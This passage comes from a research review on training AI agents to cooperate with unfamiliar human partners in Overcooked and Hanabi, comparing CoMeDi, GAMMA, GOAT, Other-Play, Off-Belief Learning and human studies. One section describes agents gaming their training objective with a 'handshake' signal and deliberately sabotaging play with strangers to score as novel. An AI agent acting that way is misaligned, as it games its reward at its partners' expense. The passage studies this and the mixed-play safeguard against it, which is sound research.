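The corner game of Rahman and colleagues illustrates the first two terms. Its players score 10 together at A or B, 8 together at C or D, 6 if only one of them goes to A or B, and otherwise nothing. Suppose α is 1 and the first convention is to go to A. Going to B is then worth 10 − 0 = 10, going to C or D is worth 8 − 6 = 2, and going to A again is worth 10 − 10 = 0, so B joins the population. Repeating A or B is now worth 0 and C or D is still worth 2, so C and D join next. CoMeDi compares each candidate only with its closest match, so being incompatible with the rest of the population doesn't raise a duplicate's value. If the weight α were below 0.5, however,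 a second copy of A would be worth more than C.

In ten runs of the game with six hidden choices, CoMeDi consistently learned the hard-to-find sequence as its second convention. A method that rewarded differences in actions almost always learned the easy convention twice.

### Why partners learn to sabotage the game

The second term rewards a convention for scoring badly with strangers, whatever the reason. The easiest way for a policy to do this is to fail on purpose with strangers, provided it can tell them from copies of itself. Sarkar and colleagues call the signal it uses to tell them apart a handshake. For example, a cook might start each game by leaving a plate in an odd place. A copy of this cook picks the plate up, and the two then work normally. If the partner leaves the plate there, the cook stops helping.

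The handshake barely lowers the score that two copies get with each other, but their score with everyone else collapses. The algorithm therefore counts the convention as new even if the cooks make soup exactly as before. People don't give such a signal, and they don't stop cooperating when it is missing.

CoMeDi removes the incentive with mixed-play, the source of the term M. A mixed-play game has two phases:

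1. Until a randomly chosen moment, each player's action comes at random from either the new convention or the earlier one. No rewards count.
2. From then on, the new convention controls both players, and the rewards count.

A policy can no longer tell from an untouched plate whether its partner is a different policy or a copy of itself. If the plate is left over from the first phase, the partner is now a copy, and sabotage would lower their score. The policy therefore does best by playing properly from any situation.

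Sarkar and colleagues tested this in a game with two players on a line of five spaces. In each of two turns, both players move one or two spaces, and they score by landing on the same space. Stepping off the line ends the game with a penalty, so no sensible player would do it. The table shows the second convention's results for different values of β.

| Weight on mixed-play (β) | Score with itself (maximum 2) | Score with the first convention | Games with the first convention in which a player steps off |
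|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.62 | −0.39 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 1.81 | 0.10 | 0% |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 0% |
| 1 | 1.90 | 0.63 | 0% |

Without mixed-play, the players sometimes stepped off the line deliberately. Giving mixed-play a weight of 0.5 stopped this and produced a convention that worked perfectly with itself. With a weight of 1, the second convention became too similar to the first, and the two played perfectly together in 24 per cent of games.

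The safeguard works only if a handshake reduces the players' reward. If players can signal at any time without losing reward, two copies can repeat the signal after the switch, and sabotage becomes worthwhile again.

### CoMeDi's results with people

For Overcooked, Sarkar and colleagues generated eight conventions in each kitchen. They trained the final agent by having it play with copies of itself while also learning to imitate all eight conventions, rather than training it as a best response to them. The agent had no memory of earlier play.

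They then recruited 25 people through Prolific. Each person played two 40-second games with each of four agents, first in Cramped Room and then in Coordination Ring. The table shows the average number of soups.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
| CoMeDi without mixed-play | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| Population rewarded for different actions | 3.36 | 2.24 |
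| Self-play | 3.68 | 2.08 |

CoMeDi's lead over each of the other agents was significant in both kitchens. The most informative comparison is with the agent trained without mixed-play, because the two differed only in that safeguard. In Coordination Ring, mixed-play added more than one soup per game.

Sarkar and colleagues also report that the agent surpassed human-level performance. This claim is based on a comparison with one expert player, who played in person with eight other people after they had played with all the agents. These pairs averaged 3.25 soups in Coordination Ring, and CoMeDi's lead over them was barely significant (p = 0.045). In Cramped Room, even the agent trained without mixed-play beat the expert's teams. A high score there may not require much cooperation, since one participant believed that CoMeDi's agent could have earned the same score alone.

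After playing with each agent, participants rated eight statements, including "The AI followed my lead when making decisions." In Coordination Ring, CoMeDi's agent received the best ratings on all eight. Sarkar and colleagues take this as a sign that it learned to follow people, which they consider important for safety because an overly assertive robot could hurt someone. But the agent lost no reward by walking in the person's direction, so the rating shows only that people found it accommodating. One participant complained that the agent sometimes broke the flow of the game, which Sarkar and colleagues attribute to its lack of memory.

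### Human-like conventions or more situations?

The agent might have done well because some of its eight conventions resembled the ways people play, or simply because learning from eight conventions exposed it to more states. To investigate, Sarkar and colleagues trained a classifier to estimate which convention a situation belonged to. They applied it to 5,000 situations from the games with people in Coordination Ring, and in 2,349 of them it gave one convention a probability above 50 per cent.

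Half of the matched situations belonged to the first convention, the one found by ordinary self-play. A quarter belonged to the third and 15 per cent to the eighth. Twenty of the 25 participants matched the first convention more often than any other, but nobody followed a single convention throughout. Sarkar and colleagues conclude that the agent benefited from several human-like conventions and from coping better when people departed from them.

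The self-play agent used the most common human convention and still scored worst, so sharing that convention was clearly not enough for a good score. In Cramped Room, only 5 per cent of the matched situations belonged to the self-play convention, and most people came closest to the fifth or second convention. CoMeDi's later conventions had evidently captured something about how people play there.

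The test does not show how much each explanation contributed. More than half of the situations in each kitchen had no clear match, and every situation depended on the agent's moves as well as the person's. A better test would include an agent that had encountered equally varied situations without learning the extra conventions.

The agent's mistakes suggest that it had not learned to adapt to people in general. In Cramped Room, it would sometimes pick up an onion and rely on the person to fetch a plate. If the person did not, it stood still holding the onion, because none of the conventions it had imitated covered that situation.

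### GAMMA: sampling new partners

A population of eight conventions may still leave out many ways of playing. GAMMA, the method of Liang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents*, uses an existing population to generate an unlimited number of new partners. It has four steps:

1. Pair up the partners in the population and record 100,000 games. Recordings of people can also be used.
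2. Train an encoder, a neural network that compresses a recording of a player into a code z of 16 numbers. Train a decoder alongside it, which predicts the player's next action from z and the game so far.
3. Draw a new code at random for each training game, and let the decoder play as the partner with that code.
4. Train the agent with these partners by reinforcement learning.

The encoder and decoder together form a variational autoencoder, and their training maximises

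E[Σₜ log p(aₜ | z, history)] − β KL(q(z | recording) ‖ N(0, I)).

The first part rewards the decoder for predicting each action aₜ. The second part penalises the encoder if its codes differ from a standard normal distribution, N(0, I). A randomly drawn code is therefore likely to resemble codes the decoder has learned to use. A code between those of two known partners may produce a partner that combines their behaviour.

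A small amount of human data can steer the sampling. Liang and colleagues encode the human recordings, compute their average code z̄, and draw new codes around z̄ instead of around zero. They also use the recordings to adjust the decoder. The decoder has already learned how to cook from the simulated games, so the scarce human data is needed only to identify which styles of play to concentrate on.

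Liang and colleagues tested nine agents with 80 people in two difficult kitchens, Counter Circuit and Multi-strategy Counter. The second has a similar layout but offers both onions and tomatoes, and adding the wrong ingredient can ruin a soup. The table shows average scores.

| Source of training partners | Counter Circuit | Multi-strategy Counter |
|---|---|---|
| Fictitious Co-Play population | 26.2 | 34.4 |
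| The same, with GAMMA | 57.9 | 65.4 |
| CoMeDi population | 56.9 | 27.1 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 72.2 | 34.7 |
| Maximum-entropy population | 76.2 | 64.0 |
| The same, with GAMMA | 81.1 | 88.3 |
| Clone of human play | 53.5 | 85.3 |
| GAMMA trained only on human data | 59.7 | 77.5 |
| GAMMA with the maximum-entropy population, steered by human data | 91.1 | 93.1 |

GAMMA raised the average score for every simulated population in both kitchens, though its gain over the maximum-entropy population in Counter Circuit was not significant. Some of the reported p-values are as low as 10⁻¹¹³, which is hardly plausible with only eighty people and suggests that the tests treated many measurements from each person as independent. The smaller differences are therefore less certain than the p-values imply.

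CoMeDi did badly in Multi-strategy Counter because its population never discovered tomato soup. Liang and colleagues explain that when a player making onion soup meets one making tomato soup, they can leave the kitchen in a state that nobody can recover from. Mixed-play, the safeguard against sabotage, rewards a convention for recovering from such encounters, so it may have discouraged a useful kind of variety. GAMMA could not make up for this, because a generator trained on games without tomato soup has no examples of it to learn from.

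Participants rated several of the GAMMA agents as more adaptive than the agents trained directly with the same partners. One person started putting onions on the counter to save time and noticed that the agent then did the same. The agent had a memory, so it could have been adapting to what its partner had done earlier, but it may have just been reacting to the onions it could see. The study did not test which. In a preliminary experiment, Liang and colleagues gave the agent an explicit code for its partner's style, which it could use to adjust its play. The agent learned faster at first, but its score fell with further training, so they left the code out of the main study.

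### Does training require human data?

Strouse and colleagues found that people did better with a Fictitious Co-Play agent than with one trained with a human clone, and argued that agents could learn to work with people without human data. In the study by Liang and colleagues, the clone-trained agent instead scored about twice as much as the Fictitious Co-Play agent in Counter Circuit and about two and a half times as much in Multi-strategy Counter.

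This study used a weak version of Fictitious Co-Play. Its partners came from eight self-play runs instead of 32, and the agent trained for about a tenth as many steps as the original. Strouse and colleagues found that cutting the runs from 32 to eight lowered the score with a human proxy by only 14 per cent. The smaller population is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reversal, although variety may matter more in a kitchen with two recipes.

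Other agents in the same study did well without human data. In Counter Circuit, the maximum-entropy agent easily outscored the clone-trained one. In Multi-strategy Counter, GAMMA with the maximum-entropy population scored slightly higher than the clone-trained agent. The steered version of GAMMA had the best average, but even it was not significantly better than the clone-trained agent in that kitchen (p = 0.43).

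Human data seems to help most when the simulated partners lack a strategy that people use, though it also improves a good population somewhat. Steering GAMMA with human data added about 10 points in Counter Circuit and 5 in Multi-strategy Counter, but the smaller gain is within the margin of error. Too little human data can do harm. In an earlier round of tests with people, the steered agent scored 104 in Multi-strategy Counter when Liang and colleagues adjusted only the decoder, but 34 when they also adjusted the encoder. They suspect that the model fitted the few available recordings too closely.

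### GOAT: searching for partners the agent handles badly

GAMMA draws its partners at random, so an agent may spend much of its training with partners it can already handle. GOAT, introduced by Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, looks for difficult partners instead. A small network called the adversary chooses the codes, and the decoder turns each code into a partner. The adversary earns a reward equal to the agent's regret:

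regret = (partner's score with itself) − (partner's score with the agent).

The agent trains to lower the regret while the adversary trains to raise it. Once the agent has learned to work with one kind of partner, that kind no longer produces much regret, so the adversary switches to another.

Suppose one partner scores 100 with itself and 40 with the agent, while another stands in a corner and scores 0 with anyone. The first partner has a regret of 60, which means the agent is missing something it could learn. The second has a regret of 0. An adversary that only minimized the team score would choose the partner in the corner. Chaudhary and colleagues tried this, and their adversary kept returning to partners that stood still. The resulting agent did worse with a human proxy than one trained on regret. Zhao and colleagues sample partners by their low scores, which has a similar weakness because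 some of those partners may score badly with everyone.

The decoder stays frozen, so the adversary can choose among the partners the decoder can produce but cannot train them to use a handshake. A penalty also discourages it from choosing codes far from those the decoder learned. These limits protect against sabotage as long as the original partners played in good faith.

However, GOAT can miss some partners because it uses the partner's score with itself as the standard. Two cooks who fill pots but never serve score nothing together, so the regret for such a partner cannot be above zero, even if the agent is failing to serve the soups the partner makes. The adversary therefore has no reason to choose partners of this kind, and GOAT will train the agent with them only by chance. They include people who prefer to stick to one job and some of the partners in Hidden-Utility Self-Play.

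Chaudhary and colleagues tested GOAT with 40 people in the same two kitchens, alongside five other agents. In Multi-strategy Counter, it scored 38 per cent higher than the previous best method. In Counter Circuit, it did not differ significantly from GAMMA or the maximum-entropy agent. The researchers suggest that all three were close to the best possible score there. But there may have been room to improve, because in the earlier study GAMMA gained another 10 points in that kitchen from human data. The p-values again look too small for the number of people, with one as low as 10⁻¹⁸⁰.

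Participants in the harder kitchen also rated GOAT as more adaptive, though about as frustrating as the other agents. GOAT outscored the clone-trained agent in both kitchens without using human data, which supports the view that such data is not essential. But the study did not include the version of GAMMA steered by human data, so it does not show whether a better search for partners can replace that data.

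### Partners described in text

A generator can only recombine the kinds of play in its training data. PopGen, which Teiletche and colleagues released in October 2026, starts from written descriptions instead. A language model writes many short descriptions of how someone might play, such as a cook who specialises in putting onions in pots, then selects the best and writes a program for each. A second model checks whether the program's play matches the description, and a third suggests corrections until the match is good enough or the attempts run out.

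Teiletche and colleagues trained agents with four such partners in each of four games, then tested them with four hand-written partners per game that the language models had not seen. The PopGen agent had the highest average score in every game. In Overcooked, it averaged 121 points, compared with 86 for CoMeDi and 63 for an agent trained with self-play partners, although the results varied widely between runs.

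The agent changed jobs to suit its partner. With a cook who filled the pot and started it, the agent served about eight soups a game. With cooks who only served, it served none and put about five onions in the pot. The agent could do this without any memory of its partner, but it must at least have learned every job. The agents trained with self-play partners almost never learned to fetch onions and put them in pots, because their partners spent most of their time doing so.

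These self-play partners were unusually poor. None of the 20 that Teiletche and colleagues examined served a soup when paired with a copy of itself, probably because this version of the game also rewarded the steps before serving. PopGen also had an advantage because the test partners were scripted cooks with fixed roles, much like its training partners. Even so, CoMeDi's agent did more than twice as well as PopGen's with the two cooks that only served.

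Teiletche and colleagues also varied the number of distinct training partners while keeping the amount of training the same. Every agent trained with one or two partners failed almost completely with at least one test partner. With three or more training partners, the average score with the worst test partner rose to as much as 39 points. Using more than four hardly improved the average score across test partners. They had not yet tested PopGen with people.

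### Partners with human reaction times

In another paper from October 2026, *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control*, Simmons, De Ath and Everson make partners more human by limiting what they can perceive and how fast they can act. The paper uses a game in which two players land a spacecraft. The agent controls the main engine and its partner controls the side thrusters, so neither can land alone.

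Each simulated partner learns to fly with its own set of limits, based on studies of human physiology. It takes 80 to 110 milliseconds on average to process what it sees and another 60 to 80 to press a key, then has to pause before acting again. It also fails to notice small changes in speed or tilt. All the partners have the same goal, a good landing, but they behave differently because their limits differ. This method avoids inventing preferences for the partners, but it leaves out people with other goals.

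To check whether the partners behave like people, Simmons and colleagues had 20 people from or connected to their department play alone. People pressed the side thrusters 0.9 times a second, while the limited partners pressed them 1.6 times and agents without limits 6.1 times. Across 22 measures of play, the limited partners were closer to people overall than the agents without limits were, but they differed from people much more than people differed from one another. On some measures, such as how often a player did nothing, the agents without limits were closer to people.

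Training with more human-like partners did not produce a better agent in cross-play. Simmons and colleagues compared agents two at a time, using partners from methods that neither agent had trained with, and theirs scored about the same as Fictitious Co-Play and population-based training. Theirs was the only agent that scored higher with other kinds of partner than with its own. But the limited partners it trained with were the hardest for every agent, so any agent's score would have had more room to rise from that starting point.

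Cross-play may also miss the benefit of training with slow and inattentive partners, since most of its test partners are neither slow nor inattentive. Simmons and colleagues plan to have 100 people play with all four types of agent, which will show whether the cross-play rankings hold with human partners.

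## Hanabi: varied partners when information is hidden

Overcooked players can see the whole kitchen, so an agent can often cope with an unfamiliar convention by watching its partner and reacting. In the card game Hanabi, players cannot see their own cards and must rely on hints. An agent that misreads a hint may not find out until the mistake loses the team a life.

The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2, 3 and 4, and a single 5. In the two-player game, each player holds five cards facing the partner. The team builds one pile per colour, from 1 up to 5, and scores a point for each card on the piles, so the top score is 25. On each turn, a player does one of three things:

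- Play a card. If it is the next card its pile needs, the team scores. If not, the team loses one of its three lives.
- Discard a card, which earns the team a hint token.
- Spend a hint token to name a colour or number and point out every matching card in the partner's hand. The team starts with eight tokens.

Players draw a new card after each play or discard, and completing a pile also earns a token. Once the deck runs out, each player has one more turn.

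### What one hint can mean

Suppose that at the start of a game, a player points to a card in the partner's hand and says that it is green. Only a green 1 is playable, and three of the ten green cards are 1s, so based on the hint alone, the card is playable with a probability of about 0.3. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) describes a convention under which players name a card's colour only if it is playable. If both players follow it, the green card is certain to be playable. But if the player who gave the hint uses colours to mark cards worth saving, and the partner plays the card, the team will probably lose a life.

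Players need such conventions because hints are scarce, as *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) points out. A two-player game allows at most 42 plays and discards, so a team that plays all 25 scoring cards can discard at most 17. That limits it to 30 hints (8 at the start, 17 from discards and 5 from completing colours). Identifying a card's colour and number normally takes two hints, although one hint can cover several cards. *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people knew about the cards they played in over 100,000 two-player games. On average, they knew 0.88 attributes per card, out of two, so they often relied on what their partner meant by a hint.

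Self-play agents also develop conventions, but other players don't know them. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game as a test for AI, found that agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero when paired. In a later study, Hu and colleagues found an agent that named a certain colour to tell its partner to discard the first card. An agent from another run took the same hint as an instruction to play the second card.

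A partner population could cover only a tiny share of these codes. Even if each of the ten possible hints simply stood for playing or discarding one of the five cards, there would be ten billion (10¹⁰) codes. Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning are designed to keep agents from forming arbitrary codes, so that the agents don't need to train with partners who use many different ones.

### Other-Play: shuffling the colours

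In the lever game, Other-Play relabelled the interchangeable levers. In Hanabi, the colours are interchangeable, because the rules treat all five alike. The algorithm shuffles them separately for each player in every training game, so a hint that one player gives as "red" may reach the other as "blue". A code that gives red a special meaning then fails. Training maximises

J(π) = E[S(π, φ(π))],

where φ is a random choice among the 120 ways of relabelling five colours, φ(π) is the same policy with its colours relabelled, and S is the expected score.

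Hu and colleagues trained 12 agents with each of several methods. Ordinary self-play agents averaged 24.0 with themselves and 2.5 in cross-play. Other-Play raised the cross-play score to 15.3. The score was 17.7 when self-play agents also learned to predict whether their own cards were playable, and 22.1 when Other-Play agents did the same. The researchers also tried training a population of agents, but this did not produce high cross-play scores.

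Shuffling removes only codes that treat one colour differently from another. One Other-Play agent used every colour hint to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are labelled. Shuffling also leaves codes based on numbers, because a 1 and a 2 have different roles in the game. The 2021 study by Hu and colleagues found that Other-Play agents consistently used number hints to tell their partner to play a card. Such an agent scored 22.8 on average with a partner that did the same, but 4.1 with one that used colour hints for this. Other-Play mostly led separate runs to the same convention, and its agents could not adjust to a different one.

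### Off-Belief Learning: taking hints at face value

Off-Belief Learning changes what an agent infers from its partner's earlier actions. It starts with a policy π₀ that acts at random, then trains a new policy π₁ on the assumption that π₀ took all past actions and π₁ will take all future ones. A random player is no more likely to point out a green 1 than a green 4, so a green hint shows only that the card is green. Training also assumes that the partner will make good use of true information from then on, so π₁ still learns to give useful hints.

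Write h for everything a player has seen so far. The method values this position as

V(h) = E[V₁(s)], with s drawn from B₀(h).

Here s is a possible full state of the game, including the player's hidden cards. B₀(h) gives the probability of each such state if the past actions came from π₀, and V₁(s) is the expected score if everyone follows π₁ from s onward.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess which. A right guess earns the pair 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can switch on a light for free, give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet, or end the game for 1 point. Self-play agents use the light as a code. In half the runs it means "dog" and in the other half "cat", so agents from different runs gain 10 points about half the time and lose 10 otherwise. Off-Belief agents treat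 the light as meaningless, so Alice removes the barrier and the pair earns 10 − 5 = 5 points every time. An agent trained as a best response to a random partner ends the game for 1 point, because a random partner's guess doesn't depend on what it sees.

Developers can repeat the procedure with π₁ in place of the random policy. The resulting level 2 agent assumes that its partner has been sharing useful facts, so it can infer something from which hint the partner chose. Each further level adds another step of this reasoning. The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi.

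| Agent | With a copy of itself | With an agent from another run | With a clone of human play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-Belief, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-Belief, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-Belief, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The level 1 agent shows that players can score almost 21 points without any conventions. It scored higher than Other-Play when paired with the human clone, but lower when paired with copies of itself. Most of the further gain with the clone came at level 2, which assumes only that the partner acts sensibly.

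In theory, Off-Belief Learning leads to a single policy for any given π₀, so separate runs should produce the same policy. This holds only when players take turns. In a single round of the left-right game, where both players choose at once, Off-Belief Learning is the same as self-play and may settle on either side.

An Off-Belief agent works with strangers by assuming little about them rather than by working out their conventions. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not capture how people can adapt to each other and create new conventions during a game.

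### The Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge

The 2025 challenge compares these methods with partner populations and with training on human data. To make the comparison repeatable, Dizdarević and colleagues built human proxies from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games on hanab.live. They first trained each proxy to imitate human play, then improved it through self-play, with a penalty for departing from the behaviour it had learned.

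The two proxies for the two-player game averaged 22.6 and 23.0 points with copies of themselves, 3 to 4 more than the clones. The clones scored zero in 11 and 18 per cent of games, usually by losing all their lives, while the proxies almost never scored zero. The proxies still predicted 63 per cent of people's actions in games not used in training, slightly fewer than the clones.

Researchers entering the challenge cannot download the proxies. They register a test in advance and play 1,000 games through an online service. To develop their agents, they can use 1,858 two-player games that Dizdarević and colleagues released. The table shows the first results for two players.

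| Method | Average score with the proxies |
|---|---|
| Off-Belief Learning, level 4 | 21.04 |
| Best response to a clone of human play | 19.41 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.01 |
| Other-Play | 13.91 |
| Self-play | 10.16 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the human conventions | 9.91 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.43 |
| Clone of human play | 2.12 |

Off-Belief Learning came first without using any human data. Fictitious Co-Play, which trains with frozen partners of varied skill, scored almost 4 points higher than plain self-play but 7 points lower than Off-Belief Learning. Dizdarević and colleagues used 144 checkpoints from 36 self-play runs as its training partners, a larger population than the original used in Overcooked. They trained the final agent with only one random seed, so another run might have scored higher or lower.

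The low score is still to be expected if each self-play partner has its own private code. Training with 36 such codes would not necessarily help an agent understand the one that people use. The agent could try to work out a new partner's code during the game, but a game has at most about 30 hints, so it would see few examples. Adding partners may not help unless they teach the agent something that also works with strangers. In *Behavioral Evaluation of Hanabi Rainbow DQN Agents and Rule-Based Agents*, Canaan, Gao and colleagues (2020) trained agents with partners that followed hand-written rules. Most agents learned to play well only with partners from their training, but training with one of the partners led to a much more general policy.

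Human data would probably have helped more if the agents had had more of it. A best response to a clone trained on the full collection scored 22.59, compared with 19.41 using only the released games. The first agent had an advantage, though, because the proxies came from the same collection. The released games are also unusually good. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI* (2026) reports that they exclude scores below 13 and games in which the team lost all its lives. They average about 23.4 points, compared with 18.5 in another sample from the same website, so an agent trained on them has few examples of how people play when things go wrong.

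DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, had no special training for Hanabi and played only 100 games under each set of instructions. Giving it a description of the human conventions nearly doubled its score. In the three-player game, it averaged 14.6 and beat the other methods in the comparison, which did not include Off-Belief Learning. Its results don't show what the much stronger models of late 2026 can do.

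All the proxies learned from players who use the H-Group conventions, a set of strategies that one online community developed. Dizdarević and colleagues argue that these players vary a good deal because they combine the strategies in different ways. Even so, a high score only shows that an agent can play with imitations of this community, and the agent may not play as well with people who learned the game at home. The proxies can react to earlier moves in a game, but unlike people, they don't learn from one game to the next.

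### Scores with people

Other-Play's advantage over self-play carried over to people in a small test. Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board game club, who each played one game with an Other-Play agent and one with a self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points and lost all their lives in 45 per cent of games with the Other-Play agent, compared with 9.15 points and 85 per cent with the self-play agent. These averages include points scored before a team lost its last life, whereas most later studies score such games as zero.

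A contest at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory produced a different ranking from the proxies. *Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (Kantack, 2021) describes the winner, which averaged 16.5 points with 21 people, about 4 more than an agent that Kantack identifies as off-belief. It weighed 12 features of each move, such as the chance that a card was playable. Kantack first fitted the weights to 376 of his own decisions, then adjusted them to score well with the resulting model of himself. Training with a simple model of one person was enough to win, perhaps because the features included the common human convention that pointing out a single card usually means it is playable.

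Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, combined human data with training partners of varied skill. They first cloned human play from about 240,000 games. To make stronger partners that still played like people, they had a search procedure look ahead and favour actions according to

P(a) ∝ π_clone(a) × exp(Q(a) / λ),

where π_clone(a) is the clone's probability of taking action a, and Q(a) is the expected score after it. A large λ keeps the partner close to the clone, while a small one gives more weight to the score. The researchers trained an agent with partners at four settings of λ, and the agent also used search during play. With copies of themselves, these partners averaged between 21.8 and 22.7 points, so they varied little in strength and played far better than the people in the recordings, who averaged 15.9.

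The researchers then recruited 56 testers. Each played one game with a human expert, one with the new agent and one with an ordinary best response to the clone. Nobody could chat or agree on conventions.

| Testers | With a human expert | With the ordinary best response | With the new agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 beginners | 9.12 | 14.82 | 14.47 |
| 23 intermediate players | 14.57 | 19.48 | 18.52 |
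| 14 experts | 23.14 | 16.93 | 19.29 |
| All, including 2 newcomers | 14.54 | 16.73 | 17.18 |

Both agents had higher overall averages than the human experts, but the standard errors are about 1.3 to 1.5 points, so even the new agent's lead could be due to chance. The experts averaged 23 points with other experts but only 9 with beginners. Hu and colleagues suggest that experts work well together because they follow a few well-known sets of conventions. Even with long experience of Hanabi, they evidently could not adapt to a beginner within one game.

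In a follow-up, experts alternated between the two agents for up to 20 games. They averaged 22.23 with the new agent and 21.21 with the ordinary best response, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.097). The experts may have learned the agents' habits over these games. Hu and colleagues did not have the resources to test the parts of their method separately, so the contribution of the varied partners is unknown.

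### Which partners people prefer

A good score does not ensure that people like playing with an agent. In *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021), 29 people each played three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, a program that follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but participants preferred SmartBot and found it more trustworthy, more reliable and easier to understand.

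Three people reached 24 points with the Other-Play agent, but all three strongly preferred SmartBot. One of them scored 57 points over three games with Other-Play and 28 with SmartBot. Experienced players rated the Other-Play agent much lower than novices did, while both groups rated SmartBot about the same. One participant complained that the agent threw away cards after receiving hints about them. Scores rose in the second set of three games, which Siu and colleagues attribute to people adapting their play.

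In a larger study, *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025) looked for measurements that predict these ratings. Each of 241 people played with two of eight agents and rated both as teammates. Off-Belief agents were among the highest rated, so people do not dislike all agents that learn. The team's score predicted the ratings only weakly, with a correlation of 0.20 once the researchers left out an agent that played at random. The variety of an agent's actions was a slightly better predictor, with a correlation of 0.30.

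An agent's average score with a wide range of other AI agents had no significant correlation with the rating people gave it. The two agents with the highest average scores used Other-Play and Any-Play, a method that Siu and colleagues describe as similar to Fictitious Co-Play, but people gave both low ratings. This is a reason not to choose agents by their scores with varied simulated partners alone, though the study had only eight agents, and other differences between them could explain the pattern.

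Obvious mistakes may be one such difference. Participants could press a button when a move seemed questionable. In 43 per cent of the cases where they pressed it after the agent played a card, the agent should have known that the card was unplayable. The Other-Play and Any-Play agents made this mistake relatively often. Siu and colleagues suggest training agents to avoid moves that look irrational to people, even when those moves might help later.

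### Adjusting to a new partner

Agents that coordinate well at a first meeting might still be slow to improve with a partner they meet repeatedly. To measure this, Nekoei, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Few-Shot Coordination*, paired trained agents with unfamiliar frozen partners and let the agents continue learning. They recorded each agent's "adaptation regret", the total number of points it missed along the way:

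R = 25T − (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_T),

where C_t is its score in game t and T is the number of games. An agent that stays at 5 points for 100 games has a regret of 2,000. One that scores 5 in its first ten games and 20 in the next ninety has a regret of 650.

The researchers tested agents trained by self-play, Other-Play and Off-Belief Learning with several sets of partners. The agents needed millions of games to adapt well to a partner trained by a different method, and a person playing ten games a day would take about 270 years to play one million. Adjusting the learning settings helped, but no agent adapted well to a group of partners without playing at least thousands of games.

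Playing well with new partners at first did not make an agent adapt to them faster. With the most varied set of partners, a self-play agent and an Off-Belief agent started with similar scores. The self-play agent was ahead after 20,000 steps of adaptation, and the Off-Belief agent overtook it only after 200,000. Adding Other-Play to self-play agents made them adapt worse.

These agents adapted by retraining their networks, which is much slower than using a memory of recent games to recognise a partner. Nekoei and colleagues point out that the agents' original training had not taught them to adapt quickly. None of the agents had trained with a partner population either, so the experiment does not show whether training with varied partners would have helped them adapt faster.

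## OvercookedV2: unfamiliar partners or unfamiliar situations

Hanabi agents fail with unfamiliar partners largely because they attach different meanings to the same hints. The original Overcooked has no hidden information, yet self-play agents often fail with unfamiliar partners there too. Gessler and colleagues argue that most of these failures come from poor state coverage. The new partner does something slightly different, such as taking another route, and the agent ends up in a situation it never encountered in training.

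They saw signs of this when they played with the 2019 agents of Carroll and colleagues on a public website. In Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen, the agent can still make soup when a person leaves plates on several counters. But when this happened, the agents often stood in a corner or kept putting an onion down and picking it up again.

### The Button Game

A small game shows how poor state coverage can look like a clash of conventions. Alice sees either a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Bob sees which light bulb comes on and guesses the animal. Both players gain 10 points if Bob is right and lose 10 if Bob is wrong. With the buttons numbered from 0, pressing button a lights bulb number

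2a + b,

where b is 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog. An even bulb therefore always means a cat and an odd bulb always means a dog, whichever button Alice presses.

Suppose Alice always pressed button 0 while the two trained together. Bob has seen only bulbs 0 and 1, and guesses correctly each time. A new Alice who prefers button 3 lights bulb 6 or 7. Bob has had no practice with these bulbs, so his guess may well be wrong.

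Gessler and colleagues trained ten pairs by self-play. Each pair succeeded, but the players failed to coordinate with partners from other pairs. A Bob who knew the odd-even rule would succeed with any Alice, so the players have nothing to agree on, even though the failures make it look as if each pair had formed a private code. In the pet game that illustrates Off-Belief Learning, by contrast, the light has no fixed meaning, so a Bob who had seen it many times still could not tell what a new Alice meant by it.

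A Bob trained with an Alice who pressed buttons at random scored perfectly with all ten of the others. This more varied partner solved the problem by lighting every bulb, not by teaching Bob to adapt to Alice. The same ambiguity affects the earlier Overcooked experiments, because their varied partners also put the agent in more varied situations.

### Practising in situations that strangers create

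To separate the two effects in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues varied the situations and kept the partner the same. They trained ten agents in each of the five original kitchens as follows:

1. Pair the agents with one another and record their games.
2. Save every tenth state from the recordings.
3. Train each agent by self-play, starting every game from a randomly chosen saved state.
4. Return to step 1, for ten rounds in all.

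The agents thus practised in situations that arise between strangers, but they trained only with copies of themselves. They trained for as many steps as a comparison group of ordinary self-play agents. The table shows average scores with a copy and in cross-play.

| Kitchen | Ordinary: with a copy | Ordinary: cross-play | Saved states: with a copy | Saved states: cross-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
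| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 277 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
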